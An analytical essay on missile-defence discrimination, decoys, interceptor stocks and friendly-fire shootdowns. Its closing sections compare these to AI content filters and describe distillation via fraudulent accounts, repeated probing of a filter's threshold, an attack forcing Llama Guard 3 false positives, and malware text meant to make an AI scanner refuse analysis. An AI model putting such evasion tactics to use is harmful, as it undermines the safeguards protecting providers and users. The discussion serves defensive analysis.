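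The agency is also much more positive about the recent record. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey quotes an internal memo of October 2025, which claimed "a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". The memo was a response to *A House of Dynamite*, a film in which the defence fails, and the senator thought the film represented the record accurately. Both sides have a point. Wright lists two intercept tests between mid-2014 and 2018, and the total in Lamb and colleagues implies only two more by 2024. Four successes in a row are encouraging, but a system that works 55 percent of the time would pass four tests in a row about one time in eleven.

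None of this is much evidence of how well the system can tell warheads from decoys, because the decoys in the tests have been easy to recognise. In 1997 and 1998 the programme flew kill vehicles past a set of objects only to test their sensors, which couldn't distinguish some of the objects from the mock warhead. Wright found that later tests left out the difficult decoys and used ones that looked quite different from the warhead.

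In the first intercept test, in 1999, the decoy was a balloon 2.2 metres across that appeared about six times as bright as the warhead. Tests in 2002 added two small balloons, which were probably less than half as bright as the warhead. Engineers gave the kill vehicle this information in advance so that it could pick out the warhead. A real attacker would be unlikely to supply such information. When the balloon failed to inflate properly in a 2000 test, the head of the programme said on camera that this was a problem "for the system that we didn't expect".

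The testers left out decoys in 2006 and 2007, and in 2008 the decoy balloons failed to deploy. The 2017 test seems to have had a single decoy, much dimmer than the warhead. The testers also made the target easier to hit by spinning the mock warhead, which kept its brightness steady. A North Korean warhead might well tumble, which would make its brightness fluctuate. Lamb and colleagues add that in every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background.

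Testing this way is understandable, because the first task was to show that one object could hit another at a closing speed of more than 7 km per second, and each test costs $200 million to $300 million. But the successful tests show far more about how well interceptors steer than about how well the system tells warheads from decoys.

Official reviewers reached much the same view. JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010), the unclassified summary of a secret study requested by Congress, said that the Missile Defense Agency had a good record of hitting test warheads, but in conditions that often did not challenge its ability to tell warheads from decoys. The panel also thought that an attacker with reasonable time, money and skill could in principle deploy countermeasures that the defence could not handle at any reasonable extra cost. But it said that much remained to be learned about how well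 such countermeasures would work in practice.

In 2012 the National Academies concluded that any practical defence operating before the terminal phase must be able to tell warheads from decoys, and that "the only alternative is to engage all credible threat objects". They thought GMD could deal with North Korea's first missiles if it worked as designed, but had shortcomings against even modestly better ones.

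The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has since reached a similar conclusion. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its assessment for the 2025 financial year, finds that GMD has shown it can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures, if all the system's sensors are working. It also finds that the tests have covered too few kinds of realistic countermeasure and too few sizes of attack. The office says that nobody can fully assess the defence's effectiveness without a detailed computer simulation of the whole defence, but the Missile Defense Agency cut the funding for one in 2024.

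### The case that discrimination is hard but possible

Supporters of missile defence still see hope of solving the problem despite these gaps. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) expresses confidence in the basic design and effectiveness of American missile defences, based on the tests so far. In an explainer on discrimination, CSIS calls the challenge "hard but not insurmountable" and hopes to meet it by combining different sensors. A decoy that looks like a warhead on one radar may not look like one to an infrared satellite or to a second radar at a different angle.

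Despite their criticisms, the National Academies were also fairly optimistic. They judged that the United States could soon distinguish warheads from decoys adequately and had a reasonable chance of staying ahead of countries such as North Korea and Iran. Their method was to have high-resolution radars and the kill vehicle's sensor watch the same objects together for several minutes, and to fire in stages so the defender could learn from the first shots. They also found that nobody was analysing the Missile Defense Agency's decades of infrared measurements from earlier flights.

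This judgement deserves weight because the committee had seen classified evidence. But it applied to a redesigned system with new interceptors and more high-resolution radars, which the Pentagon did not build. Lamb and colleagues report that the Pentagon chose gradual improvements instead, including the new Alaskan radar, which has lower resolution.

Better discrimination would save interceptors. With the usual eleven objects and leakage capped at 10 percent, raising the k factor from 1 to 2 cuts the average number of objects engaged from 7.0 to 3.3. At four interceptors per object, a radar that achieved this would save about 15 interceptors, worth about $1 billion, in a single attack and leave most of the stock for the next missile.

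Nobody has published a k factor for the Alaskan radar. In June 2025 the radar tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile and passed the data to GMD, which simulated an intercept. The test showed that the parts of the system could work together, though no kill vehicle had to choose a target in flight. The Missile Defense Agency is also developing a satellite to distinguish warheads from decoys and debris. Its director told the Senate in May 2025 that the agency was working on a prototype, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon to Deploy Discriminating Space Sensor for Ballistic Threat*. An earlier plan for tracking satellites ended in 2013, partly because the satellites would have been too far from the missiles to help much with discrimination.

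The other hope is to make broad engagement cheaper by putting several kill vehicles on each interceptor. The Pentagon had a programme to do this but cancelled it shortly before the National Academies began their study, arguing that missiles expected in the next few years would not carry sophisticated decoys. The National Academies had reservations about the decision and described the programme as a hedge against failing to tell warheads from decoys. The Next Generation Interceptor revives the idea and will also be better at receiving data from the ground.

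If each of the 21 planned interceptors carried four kill vehicles, they would add 84 to the existing 44, for a total of 128. At four kill vehicles per object, the defence could then engage 32 objects, almost three times as many as today, without getting any better at telling warheads from decoys.

With four kill vehicles on a $580 million interceptor, each kill vehicle would cost $145 million, about twice the price of a whole interceptor today. The new design would need at least eight kill vehicles per interceptor to match the present cost per shot. The defender could also lose several shots at once if the kill vehicles failed to separate from their booster, as happened with single kill vehicles in tests in 2000 and 2013. The defender could limit the damage by aiming each interceptor's kill vehicles at different objects, so that the four shots at any one object come from four different rockets.

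Lamb and colleagues expected the first of these interceptors in 2028, and the Arms Control Association has since given a date of 2030. Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, reports some progress after motor problems caused an 18-month delay.

### Would Golden Dome avoid the decoys?

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger missile defence, now called Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in orbit. Their main attraction is that they might hit a missile in its boost phase, before it releases any decoys.

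Critics doubt that boost-phase defence would work for long. Wright (2026) notes in *Space-based Missile Defense* that North Korea's newer long-range missile seems to burn out in less than three minutes, and that missiles can release their decoys within 10 to 20 seconds after that. An attacker could also launch several missiles together, some of them cheap rockets without nuclear warheads, and the defence would have to commit its interceptors before it could tell them apart. A decoy rocket must cost far more than a balloon, but it would bring back the choice that boost-phase defence was supposed to remove.

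The Pentagon and its contractors have also proposed using the orbiting interceptors in midcourse, where they would have perhaps 15 minutes to reach a target. In *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (Defense One, 2026), two MIT physicists object that this would cost more and leave the original problem unsolved. An interceptor in orbit is no better at recognising a warhead than one launched from Alaska, and engaging every object would take a vast number of interceptors. The satellites would also need replacing about every ten years, even if no one attacked.

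Golden Dome's supporters reply that technology has improved. Guetlein, the head of the programme, told the Senate that it is achievable and that the necessary technology already exists. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points to cheaper space launches and to advances in sensors, computing and AI. These may well make it easier to tell warheads from decoys, but neither statement cites a test in which a defence did so against realistic decoys. CSIS's *Why Golden Dome for America* supports the project but concedes that the administration has largely failed to make the case for it. Much of the programme is secret, so better evidence may exist.

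Missile defence is more feasible when its goals are limited. The programme's leaders now say that they will concentrate first on defending against a strike on the country's leadership or an attack by an emerging missile power such as North Korea. The Pentagon's testers think the present system could stop such an attack if it consisted of a few missiles with simple decoys. But Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, write that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 long-range missiles, with several warheads each and sophisticated countermeasures. Even if each missile carried only one warhead and ten good decoys, the defence would face 220 objects. Engaging each object with four of today's interceptors would take 880 interceptors and cost about $62 billion.

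## What has engaging too much cost in war?

GMD has never fired at an attacking missile, so its 44 interceptors have run out only in hypothetical attacks. Shorter-range defences have fought two large campaigns since June 2025 and used interceptors far faster than factories could replace them. In earlier wars, and again in 2026, air defences also shot down aircraft that were no threat to them. These two kinds of loss need separate treatment because a government can reverse only the first, by buying more interceptors.

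### How fast the interceptors went

The United States relies on three main interceptors against shorter-range ballistic missiles. Army batteries launch Patriot and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), which reaches farther and higher than Patriot. Navy ships launch the SM-3.

Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel over 12 days in June 2025. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* cites reports that American forces fired more than 150 THAAD and about 80 SM-3 interceptors, in addition to those Israel fired. CNN's *US Used About a Quarter of its High-End Missile Interceptors* puts the THAAD figure at 100 to 150. At $15 million each, 150 THAAD interceptors cost about $2.25 billion, but the size of the stock mattered more than the money, because American forces had received only 534 for operational use since the programme began.

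A larger war began on 28 February 2026. Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the first four days, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, though the rate then fell steeply. CSIS estimated that American forces fired between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriots in the 39 days before a ceasefire, which Fox News reported was more than half the prewar stock. The ceasefire did not hold, and by late July the Patriot stock was down by about 65 percent.

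The stocks are secret, so CSIS estimates them from budget documents, reported use and data from Gulf countries. The table combines CSIS's July estimates, as reported by Stars and Stripes (2026), with an earlier SM-3 estimate from Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026) and the replacement dates in Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*.

| Interceptor | Stock before the 2026 war | Estimated stock left | Return to the prewar level |
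|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | about 2,200 | 759–827 (July) | after May 2029 |
| THAAD | 452 | 234–278 (July) | end of 2029 |
| SM-3 | 410 | 160–280 (April) | early 2029 |

The THAAD figures are in dispute. CNN's sources said in August that nearly 80 percent of the stock was gone, according to Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026), which would leave about 90 of the 452 interceptors. CSIS's July estimate implies that American forces had used between 38 and 48 percent, and its November update still put the figure at around half, according to J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026), an automated summary. Officials also told the Washington Post in May that about half the stock had been used, Ynetnews reported.

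Part of the gap may come from the starting figure. In April CSIS estimated that the United States had begun the war with 360 THAAD interceptors and might have fired as many as 290, or 81 percent, as Responsible Statecraft noted. By July CSIS had raised the starting figure to 452. The extra 92 are close to the 100 interceptors on order in late 2025, and Park found in newer budget papers that earlier orders were arriving ahead of schedule. But CNN's sources were describing the military's own inventory, so CSIS may be too optimistic.

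Replacement interceptors typically start arriving about three years after they are ordered, even when Congress provides the money. Lockheed Martin plans to raise its THAAD capacity from 96 interceptors a year to 400 and its Patriot output from about 650 to 2,000. About half the Patriots now go to other countries, including Ukraine, which needs them against Russian missiles. In November, US government auditors found that the Pentagon had no overall plan for rebuilding its stocks, according to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon lacks unified plan to rebuild stockpiles drained by Iran war* (2026).

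### What a shortage does to the firing rules

A defender who is running short of interceptors has to become more selective. Park warns in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that the United States and its partners may have to "take more risks with interceptions". That could mean firing one interceptor at a missile instead of two, or ignoring a missile that seems likely to hit something unimportant. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Military Times in the first week of the 2026 war that she expected American forces to stop trying to intercept everything long before they ran out of interceptors.

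The shortage may also have affected decisions about whether to attack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) cites a report that President Trump called off a major strike on Iran in July because interceptors were short. The Pentagon denies that it is short of anything it needs. CSIS agrees that the stocks were enough for this war, but sees the danger in a later war against China. It thinks the administration considers winning the present war more important than saving weapons for one that may never happen. Under the cost rule, this amounts to judging that a saved interceptor is unlikely to be needed later.

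It is harder to show that crews have already changed their rules. In the June 2025 war, the share of Iranian missiles that got through rose from 8 percent in the first week to 25 percent on the last day, according to figures from the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA) reported by CNN. Rationing interceptors would produce this pattern, but analysts also pointed out that Iran had begun firing more sophisticated missiles and had shifted its aim towards cities, which they thought were less well defended.

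There is better evidence that defenders save their best interceptors for the targets that need them. CSIS found that American forces had only rarely fired Patriots or similarly expensive missiles at cheap drones, though Gulf states may have done so early in the war. A Patriot costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone about $35,000. American and Gulf forces mostly used aircraft with guns or air-to-air missiles instead, though some of those missiles cost $1 million each. Defenders can choose a cheaper weapon for drones because drones are easy enough to tell apart from ballistic missiles.

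### Real missiles, not decoys

Most of the interceptors fired in these two wars were aimed at real missiles, so a defence that could perfectly tell warheads from decoys would still have used up much of the same stock. The figures show how each shot depletes a stock that takes years to replace, but they are little help in estimating how many interceptors are wasted on decoys mistaken for warheads.

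They do suggest that the United States was firing fewer interceptors per target than GMD would need. JINSA estimated that American and Israeli defences brought down 201 missiles in June 2025, and that THAAD accounted for almost half of them. If so, 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors stopped nearly 100 missiles, or about 1 to 1.5 interceptors per missile. At four or five per object, the same number of interceptors would have covered only 20 to 38 objects.

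Some of the shots may still have gone to the wrong object. Several of Iran's missile types release their warhead from the spent rocket body, which then falls along a similar path, so each missile presents at least two large objects. The public totals don't separate shots at warheads from shots at rocket bodies or debris. The evidence from the 1991 Gulf War is clearer. Iraq had lengthened its Scud missiles to increase their range, and many broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere. The pieces acted as accidental decoys, and Patriot batteries wasted interceptors on some of them.

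### Why Iron Dome can ignore most rockets

Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, protects towns against short-range rockets, most of them unguided. When its radar detects a launch, a computer works out where the rocket will land. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the crew lets it fall, which saves an interceptor.

In eight days of fighting in November 2012, the Israeli military counted 1,506 rockets fired from Gaza. Of these, 152 failed at launch, 875 landed in open areas, 58 hit built-up areas, and Iron Dome intercepted 421. Trying to stop all 1,354 rockets that flew would have taken almost three times as many interceptors. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, argued that many of the claimed interceptions had not destroyed the rocket's warhead. Even if he was right, the defence still saved interceptors by not firing at every rocket.

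Forecasting where a rocket will land takes little extra work because the radar has to track it anyway. Once the motor burns out, gravity and air resistance determine an unguided rocket's path. Without air resistance, a rocket launched at 45 degrees with speed v would travel a distance of v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a range of 40 km, v is about 630 metres per second. If the radar's estimate of the speed is wrong by 1 percent, the predicted range is wrong by about 2 percent, or 800 metres. That is often accurate enough to tell whether the rocket will hit a town or a field, and the forecast improves as the radar tracks the rocket for longer.

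Iron Dome is also hard to fool because, unlike GMD, it doesn't have to identify what is inside the object it is tracking. An attacker can change the predicted impact point only by changing the rocket's course, and a rocket headed for a field doesn't need to be intercepted.

The forecast supplies the cost of a miss in the cost rule. The rocket is a real weapon and may well carry explosives, but letting it through does almost no harm, so the policy saves interceptors without increasing the danger to the town.

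The same method would not help GMD, because the balloons are heading for the same place as the warhead. It also works less well against guided missiles, which can change course late in their flight.

### When the harmless object is an aircraft

A false positive in these examples wastes one of the defender's interceptors. If friendly jets or airliners are also flying in the war zone, a false positive can kill people.

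On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The battery also received no answer to its electronic request for identification, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The Patriot crew's rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide.

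Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a ballistic missile, and killed the pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Patriot was designed to work largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, and crews had learned to trust it. But in 2003 it engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile. With some 60 batteries operating, even a very rare error was likely to occur somewhere. The board recommended changes to the software, displays and training to give operators more control. The British inquiry called for narrower criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, and the rules for engaging them changed after the shootdown.

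The rarity of missiles helps explain these errors. Suppose shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through. With 4,000 aircraft for every missile, a battery should fire only if a missile is at least 4,000 times as likely as an aircraft to produce the evidence observed. A broad match to a missile's flight path and an unanswered radio signal are much weaker evidence than that.

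The worst case of this kind at sea was Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. One operator reported a military transponder code, and others said the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The pilots did not answer repeated warnings, some of which were sent on a military frequency that an airliner couldn't receive. The captain fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

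The ship's own recordings showed that the airliner had been climbing throughout and transmitting a civilian code. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, suggested that the operator had picked up the military code from another aircraft, probably one on the ground at Bandar Abbas. He also concluded that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted what their screens showed to fit that expectation. He recommended showing altitude on the ship's large displays and improving coordination with civilian air traffic control.

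The rules of engagement mattered too. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the frigate had not fired at the jet. Afterwards the United States made clear that captains could fire at an aircraft that showed hostile intent, without waiting for it to attack. This was a reasonable response to the failure to engage a real threat, but it made captains more likely to fire at a harmless aircraft by mistake.

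Stricter firing rules do not help if crews break them. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's investigators said the unit had not properly realigned its equipment after moving, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran's airport but appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator was supposed to get permission before firing, but he fired after failing to reach his commanders. A Canadian government review blamed Iranian authorities for leaving the airspace open while their forces expected an attack. Canada then led an international effort to persuade governments to warn airlines or close their airspace sooner.

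Such mistakes still happen with modern equipment. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirmed that the Kuwaitis had fired by mistake and that all six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that investigators suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet rather than a ground battery. JNS valued the three aircraft at about $120 million, the price of eight THAAD interceptors. The early reports did not explain what the Kuwaitis saw or which rules they followed, so the case is weak evidence against any particular firing rule.

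### Empty space and shared airspace

The cost rule leads to very different conclusions in these two settings. Above the atmosphere, the only harm from a false positive is that the wasted interceptor can't be used later.

The false positive on the *Vincennes* killed 290 people. If the captain expected a missed attack to kill 37, as one had on the *Stark*, then, counting only deaths, he should have fired only if the chance of an attack was above 290/(290 + 37), or about 89 percent. If he expected to lose everyone on his ship, some 400 people, the threshold would still have been 42 percent. Having more missiles would not have changed either threshold.

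Engaging every doubtful object in shared airspace is therefore defensible only when letting a threat through would be far worse than destroying an aircraft full of people, or when the defender has good reason to think no such aircraft is there. Closing the airspace can help provide that reason, because it removes most of the harmless aircraft that a crew might mistake for a threat.

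## How do attackers respond to a defence that engages everything?

The examples so far have mostly fixed the number of decoys at ten, but a real attacker chooses that number after studying the defence. Weiner and Rocklin treat the contest as a game with three moves:

1. The defender builds the system, which fixes the number of interceptors and the k factor.
2. The attacker decides how many warheads and how many decoys to send.
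3. The defender observes the attack and sets the threshold.

The attacker can't send unlimited numbers of both, because a missile can lift only so much weight. Let M₀ be the number of warheads the missiles could carry without any decoys, and R the number of decoys that can replace one warhead. An attack with M warheads and N decoys then has to satisfy

M + N/R = M₀

An attacker can replace each warhead with a few heavy decoys, which can resemble it closely, or with many light decoys, which are usually easier to recognise.

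The attacker assumes that the defender will pick the best threshold for whatever arrives, and looks for the mix that gets the most warheads through despite that threshold. Because the defender moves first, it has to prepare for that mix.

In this game the attacker knows the number of interceptors and may know the k factor, but doesn't know the threshold, which seems realistic. Sessler and colleagues point out that a missile defence takes years to build, so an attacker has time to design decoys for that particular system. But the defender's last move is harder to observe. CSIS notes that an update to the software that picks out warheads could make a decoy obsolete without the attacker finding out.

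### When decoys are worth their weight

In Weiner and Rocklin's main example, the attacker can send ten warheads or replace any of them with ten decoys each. The defender has a k factor of 3 and eight, ten or twelve perfect interceptors. The table shows the average number of warheads that get through, calculated from their formula for the expected number of shots. The threshold is set so that the defender uses the whole inventory on average.

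| Attack | 8 interceptors | 10 interceptors | 12 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 warheads, no decoys | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 warheads, 10 decoys | 1.3 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 8 warheads, 20 decoys | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 7 warheads, 30 decoys | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.141 |
| 6 warheads, 40 decoys | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.143 |
| 5 warheads, 50 decoys | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Against eight interceptors, the best attack uses no decoys. Ten warheads exhaust the defence, and two are certain to get through. If the attacker replaces one warhead with ten decoys, the sensors recognise nearly all of the decoys. Together the decoys draw only about a quarter of a shot on average, so they save about a quarter of a warhead, which is less than the one the attacker gave up.

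Once the defender has ten interceptors, an attack with ten warheads and no decoys fails completely, so the attacker loses nothing by giving up a warhead. Replacing two warheads with 20 decoys gets an average of 0.29 warheads through, and replacing more than two lowers that average because too few warheads remain. With twelve interceptors, the defender would have two left after shooting down all ten warheads, so the attacker needs more decoys to use them up. The best attack is then six warheads and 40 decoys, by a tiny margin.

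Attackers therefore use more decoys against a larger interceptor inventory, but fewer warheads get through. The best attack gets an average of two warheads through against eight interceptors and 0.14 against twelve.

Better sensors can make decoys almost useless. If k rises from 3 to 5, a defender with ten interceptors lets through fewer than one warhead per thousand attacks, whichever mix in the table the attacker chooses.

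When interceptors sometimes miss, an attacker can do better without decoys. Weiner and Rocklin also modelled a defence with two layers, one in midcourse and one near the target, in which each interceptor failed 5 percent of the time. When the midcourse layer had one interceptor for each warhead the attacker could carry, the best attack replaced 18 percent of the warheads with decoys. When it had more than 1.6 interceptors per warhead, the best attack used no decoys. A real warhead always has some chance of getting past the interceptors, whereas a decoy contributes nothing if the sensors recognise it.

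### Why disguise hurts a selective defence

These results assume that the defender knows what warheads look like. Antisimulation, in which the attacker makes the warhead look like a decoy, undermines that assumption.

Disguising the warhead may lead the defender to discard it after a quick first look. Sessler and colleagues point out that the attacker can also add a decoy that looks like a bare warhead, giving the defender an attractive target.

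Suppose a defender with four perfect interceptors faces the usual eleven objects, and the warhead is disguised so well that it looks less like a warhead than any other object does. Firing at the four most suspicious objects would then always miss the warhead. Firing at four objects at random would hit it 36 percent of the time, so the defender would do better to ignore the sensors.

A defender who expected this trick could fire at the least suspicious objects first. But the attacker can make all eleven objects look different, so that neither rule works. If the defender has eleven interceptors and keeps every object on the list, it can engage them all without guessing, which is the best argument for the policy when the opponent is clever.

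### Does engaging everything make decoys pointless?

An engage-all policy removes one reason for an attacker to use decoys. Decoys can deceive a defender about which object to shoot, but this doesn't work against a defender who shoots at everything.

Weiner and Rocklin's example provides a test. Suppose the defender has twelve perfect interceptors and fires at every object, without using the sensors, until the interceptors run out. If the objects arrive in random order, each one has a 12/(M + N) chance of being hit, so the average number of warheads that get through is

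M × (1 − 12/(M + N))

With no decoys, the defender shoots down all ten warheads. The best attack is now seven warheads and 30 decoys, which gets an average of 4.7 warheads through. The same defender with a k factor of 3 and the best threshold would let through only 0.14. Trying to engage everything gives the attacker a much stronger reason to use decoys.

Engaging everything makes decoys useless only if the defender can't run out of interceptors. The largest attack that still includes a warhead has one warhead and 90 decoys, so a defender with 91 perfect interceptors would stop any attack. At four interceptors per object, as in the plans for GMD, the defender would need 364.

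Even then, the attacker can carry more decoys by making them lighter and less convincing, because the defender fires at every object regardless of its appearance. If 100 light decoys can replace one warhead, the defender needs 901 interceptors instead of 91. The defender can prevent this by not firing at objects that it can confidently rule out from sensor data, so even an engage-all policy needs some discrimination.

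Sessler and colleagues give an example closer to a real attack. Ten missiles together release two warheads and 500 decoys, and the defender has 250 interceptors and can't tell the objects apart. Even if every interceptor hits its target, one or both warheads get through at least 75 percent of the time. If the defender assigned four interceptors to each object, it could cover only 62 of the 502 objects, and one or both warheads would get through more than 98 percent of the time.

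The defender also can't be sure that the ten missiles carry any warheads. They might carry only decoys, with the real attack to follow once the interceptors are gone. On some flight paths the attacker could delay releasing the decoys until the defender had launched its interceptors, so the defender would have to decide how many to fire before knowing how many objects it would face. But a defender with powerful radars might observe the release and identify the warhead.

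### The cost of a decoy and the cost of a shot

Whether a defender can afford to keep up depends largely on the cost exchange, which compares what the attacker pays to add an object with what the defender pays to engage it. At about $70 million per interceptor and four interceptors per object, the United States would spend about $280 million to engage each additional credible decoy.

The price of a decoy is harder to establish. A balloon decoy costs very little to make, but CSIS argues that most of the expense is in finding out whether it works. The United States took almost a decade to develop chaff, and by 1991 a single test flight could cost $100 million. The main American programme for such countermeasures had spent $1.9 billion by 1978 ($9.4 billion in 2024 dollars), although this included work on new warhead designs.

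That is a lot of money for a country like North Korea. But if such a programme produced decoys that the defence had to engage, interceptors for the first 34 decoys would cost the defender the same amount. An attacker could probably also accept less reliable decoys than the United States wanted.

The Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* concludes that an attacker also had a cost advantage over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a national missile defence, because it could add warheads or decoys relatively cheaply. Lamb and colleagues write more cautiously that the advantage at any moment depends on the two sides' relative costs and on how much each is prepared to spend.

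In Ukraine, shooting down one of Russia's jet-powered attack drones costs anywhere from $2,000 to $4 million depending on the weapon used, and only cheap interceptor drones keep the defence affordable, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*. Attackers can lose their cost advantage too. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) notes that the new drones are no longer cheap, which was the main attraction of the older ones, and that the competition is draining both countries' budgets. These prices are for shooting down real weapons, not decoys, and nobody yet has a similarly cheap interceptor for warheads in space.

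An attacker with plenty of warheads may decide not to bother with decoys. In 1969 the US Air Force judged that an attack using only warheads was "the least risky approach" against a sophisticated defence. It had good reason to doubt its decoys, since the Navy's first set of countermeasures for the Polaris missile included chaff cut to the wrong length for the Soviet radars and decoys too small for those radars to see. Putting several warheads on each missile cost about as much as adding decoys and was more certain to work.

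Countries with few warheads don't have that option. Sessler and colleagues expected new missile powers to be short of the nuclear material needed for warheads, which would make decoys the cheaper way to overwhelm a defence. The American system is meant mainly for such opponents, so its attackers will probably have a strong reason to use decoys.

### How the game changes for an AI filter

Somebody who wants dangerous help from an AI model can hide among users who ask ordinary questions about biology, computer security or anything else that resembles the dangerous request. Unlike a missile attacker, they don't have to build decoys or give up warheads to make room for them, and their main task is to resemble the other users.

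Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes attackers who deliberately used this cover. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of violating its terms of service by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to make them harder to detect. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

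In a typical request, the attackers asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Thousands of real analysts might ask for the same thing, so blocking every such request would have stopped a lot of honest work. Anthropic could recognise the campaign only when it saw variations of the request arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Judging requests in groups helped it distinguish attacks from honest use better than judging them one at a time.

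A company can change its filter far faster than a government can build a radar, but its opponents can also adapt quickly, which reduces the company's advantage. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Attackers can also test a filter repeatedly. A country that fires nuclear missiles is unlikely to get a second chance, but a user whose request is refused can usually send another. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of passing, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter tends to treat similar requests alike. Each failure also gives the company more evidence against the account. But the attacker gradually learns roughly where the threshold is, which Weiner and Rocklin's attacker never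 knows.

Blocking a whole subject removes much of that advantage. If the filter refuses every question on the subject, attackers learn little from a refusal about which questions the company considers most dangerous, and persistence doesn't help them as long as the filter recognises the subject.

Automated blocking also has almost no inventory to use up. Refusing the millionth request takes about as little computation as refusing the first, so an attacker gains nothing by flooding the filter with decoys. The claim that engaging everything removes the reason for decoys is therefore closer to true for an AI filter than for a missile defence.

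An attacker can still benefit from disguise, either by making a request appear to belong to a subject the company doesn't block or by posing as a customer with special access. Any exemption becomes more valuable to an attacker as the company blocks more. Anthropic says it has strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most often.

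Inventory matters again when a filter or monitor passes doubtful cases to people, because reviewers' time is limited. Harmless cases that look alarming can then help an attacker, since each one delays the review of a real threat. ESET, a cybersecurity company, warns that attackers could exploit the delays that human review causes in AI security tools. If a company using such a tool stops all work until a reviewer is free, an attacker can't use the delay to get a dangerous action through, but can use it to hold up everyone else's work.

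### Provoking false positives on purpose

Attackers use missile decoys to provoke false positives so that the defender wastes interceptors. With AI filters, attackers can provoke false positives to stop other people from using the system.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether attackers could raise the false-positive rates of several safety systems. In their strongest result, adding a short, apparently harmless text to other users' requests made Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 reject more than 97 percent of them. The attack was demanding because it required full knowledge of the classifier and a way to alter other people's requests. But it shows that a classifier's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic can be a poor guide to its rate when someone is trying to raise it. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should test for both.

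Lowering the threshold probably makes it easier for attackers to get harmless requests blocked. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the score of a typical harmless request, an attacker has to raise that score by two standard deviations to get the request blocked. If the company lowers the threshold by one standard deviation to miss fewer threats, the attacker has to raise the score by only one. A company that blocks an entire subject already refuses every harmless request about it, even without an attack.

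Attackers can also get a threat through by provoking a refusal. ESET found that a Russia-aligned group attacking a target in Ukraine had put text in a malicious program to make an AI security scanner refuse to examine the rest of it. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a similar attempt and adds that conventional malware detection still works against it. Neither source reports that the trick succeeded against a real scanner.

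The effect of such a refusal depends on how the surrounding system responds. If it treats an unexamined file as safe, the malicious program leaks through. If it blocks every file the scanner refuses to read, it stops the malicious program, but anyone who can add text to a legitimate file can get that file blocked too. ESET recommends that a missing verdict trigger further checks and that no AI model have sole authority to declare a file safe.

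## Do AI companies already block broadly when their filters cannot discriminate?

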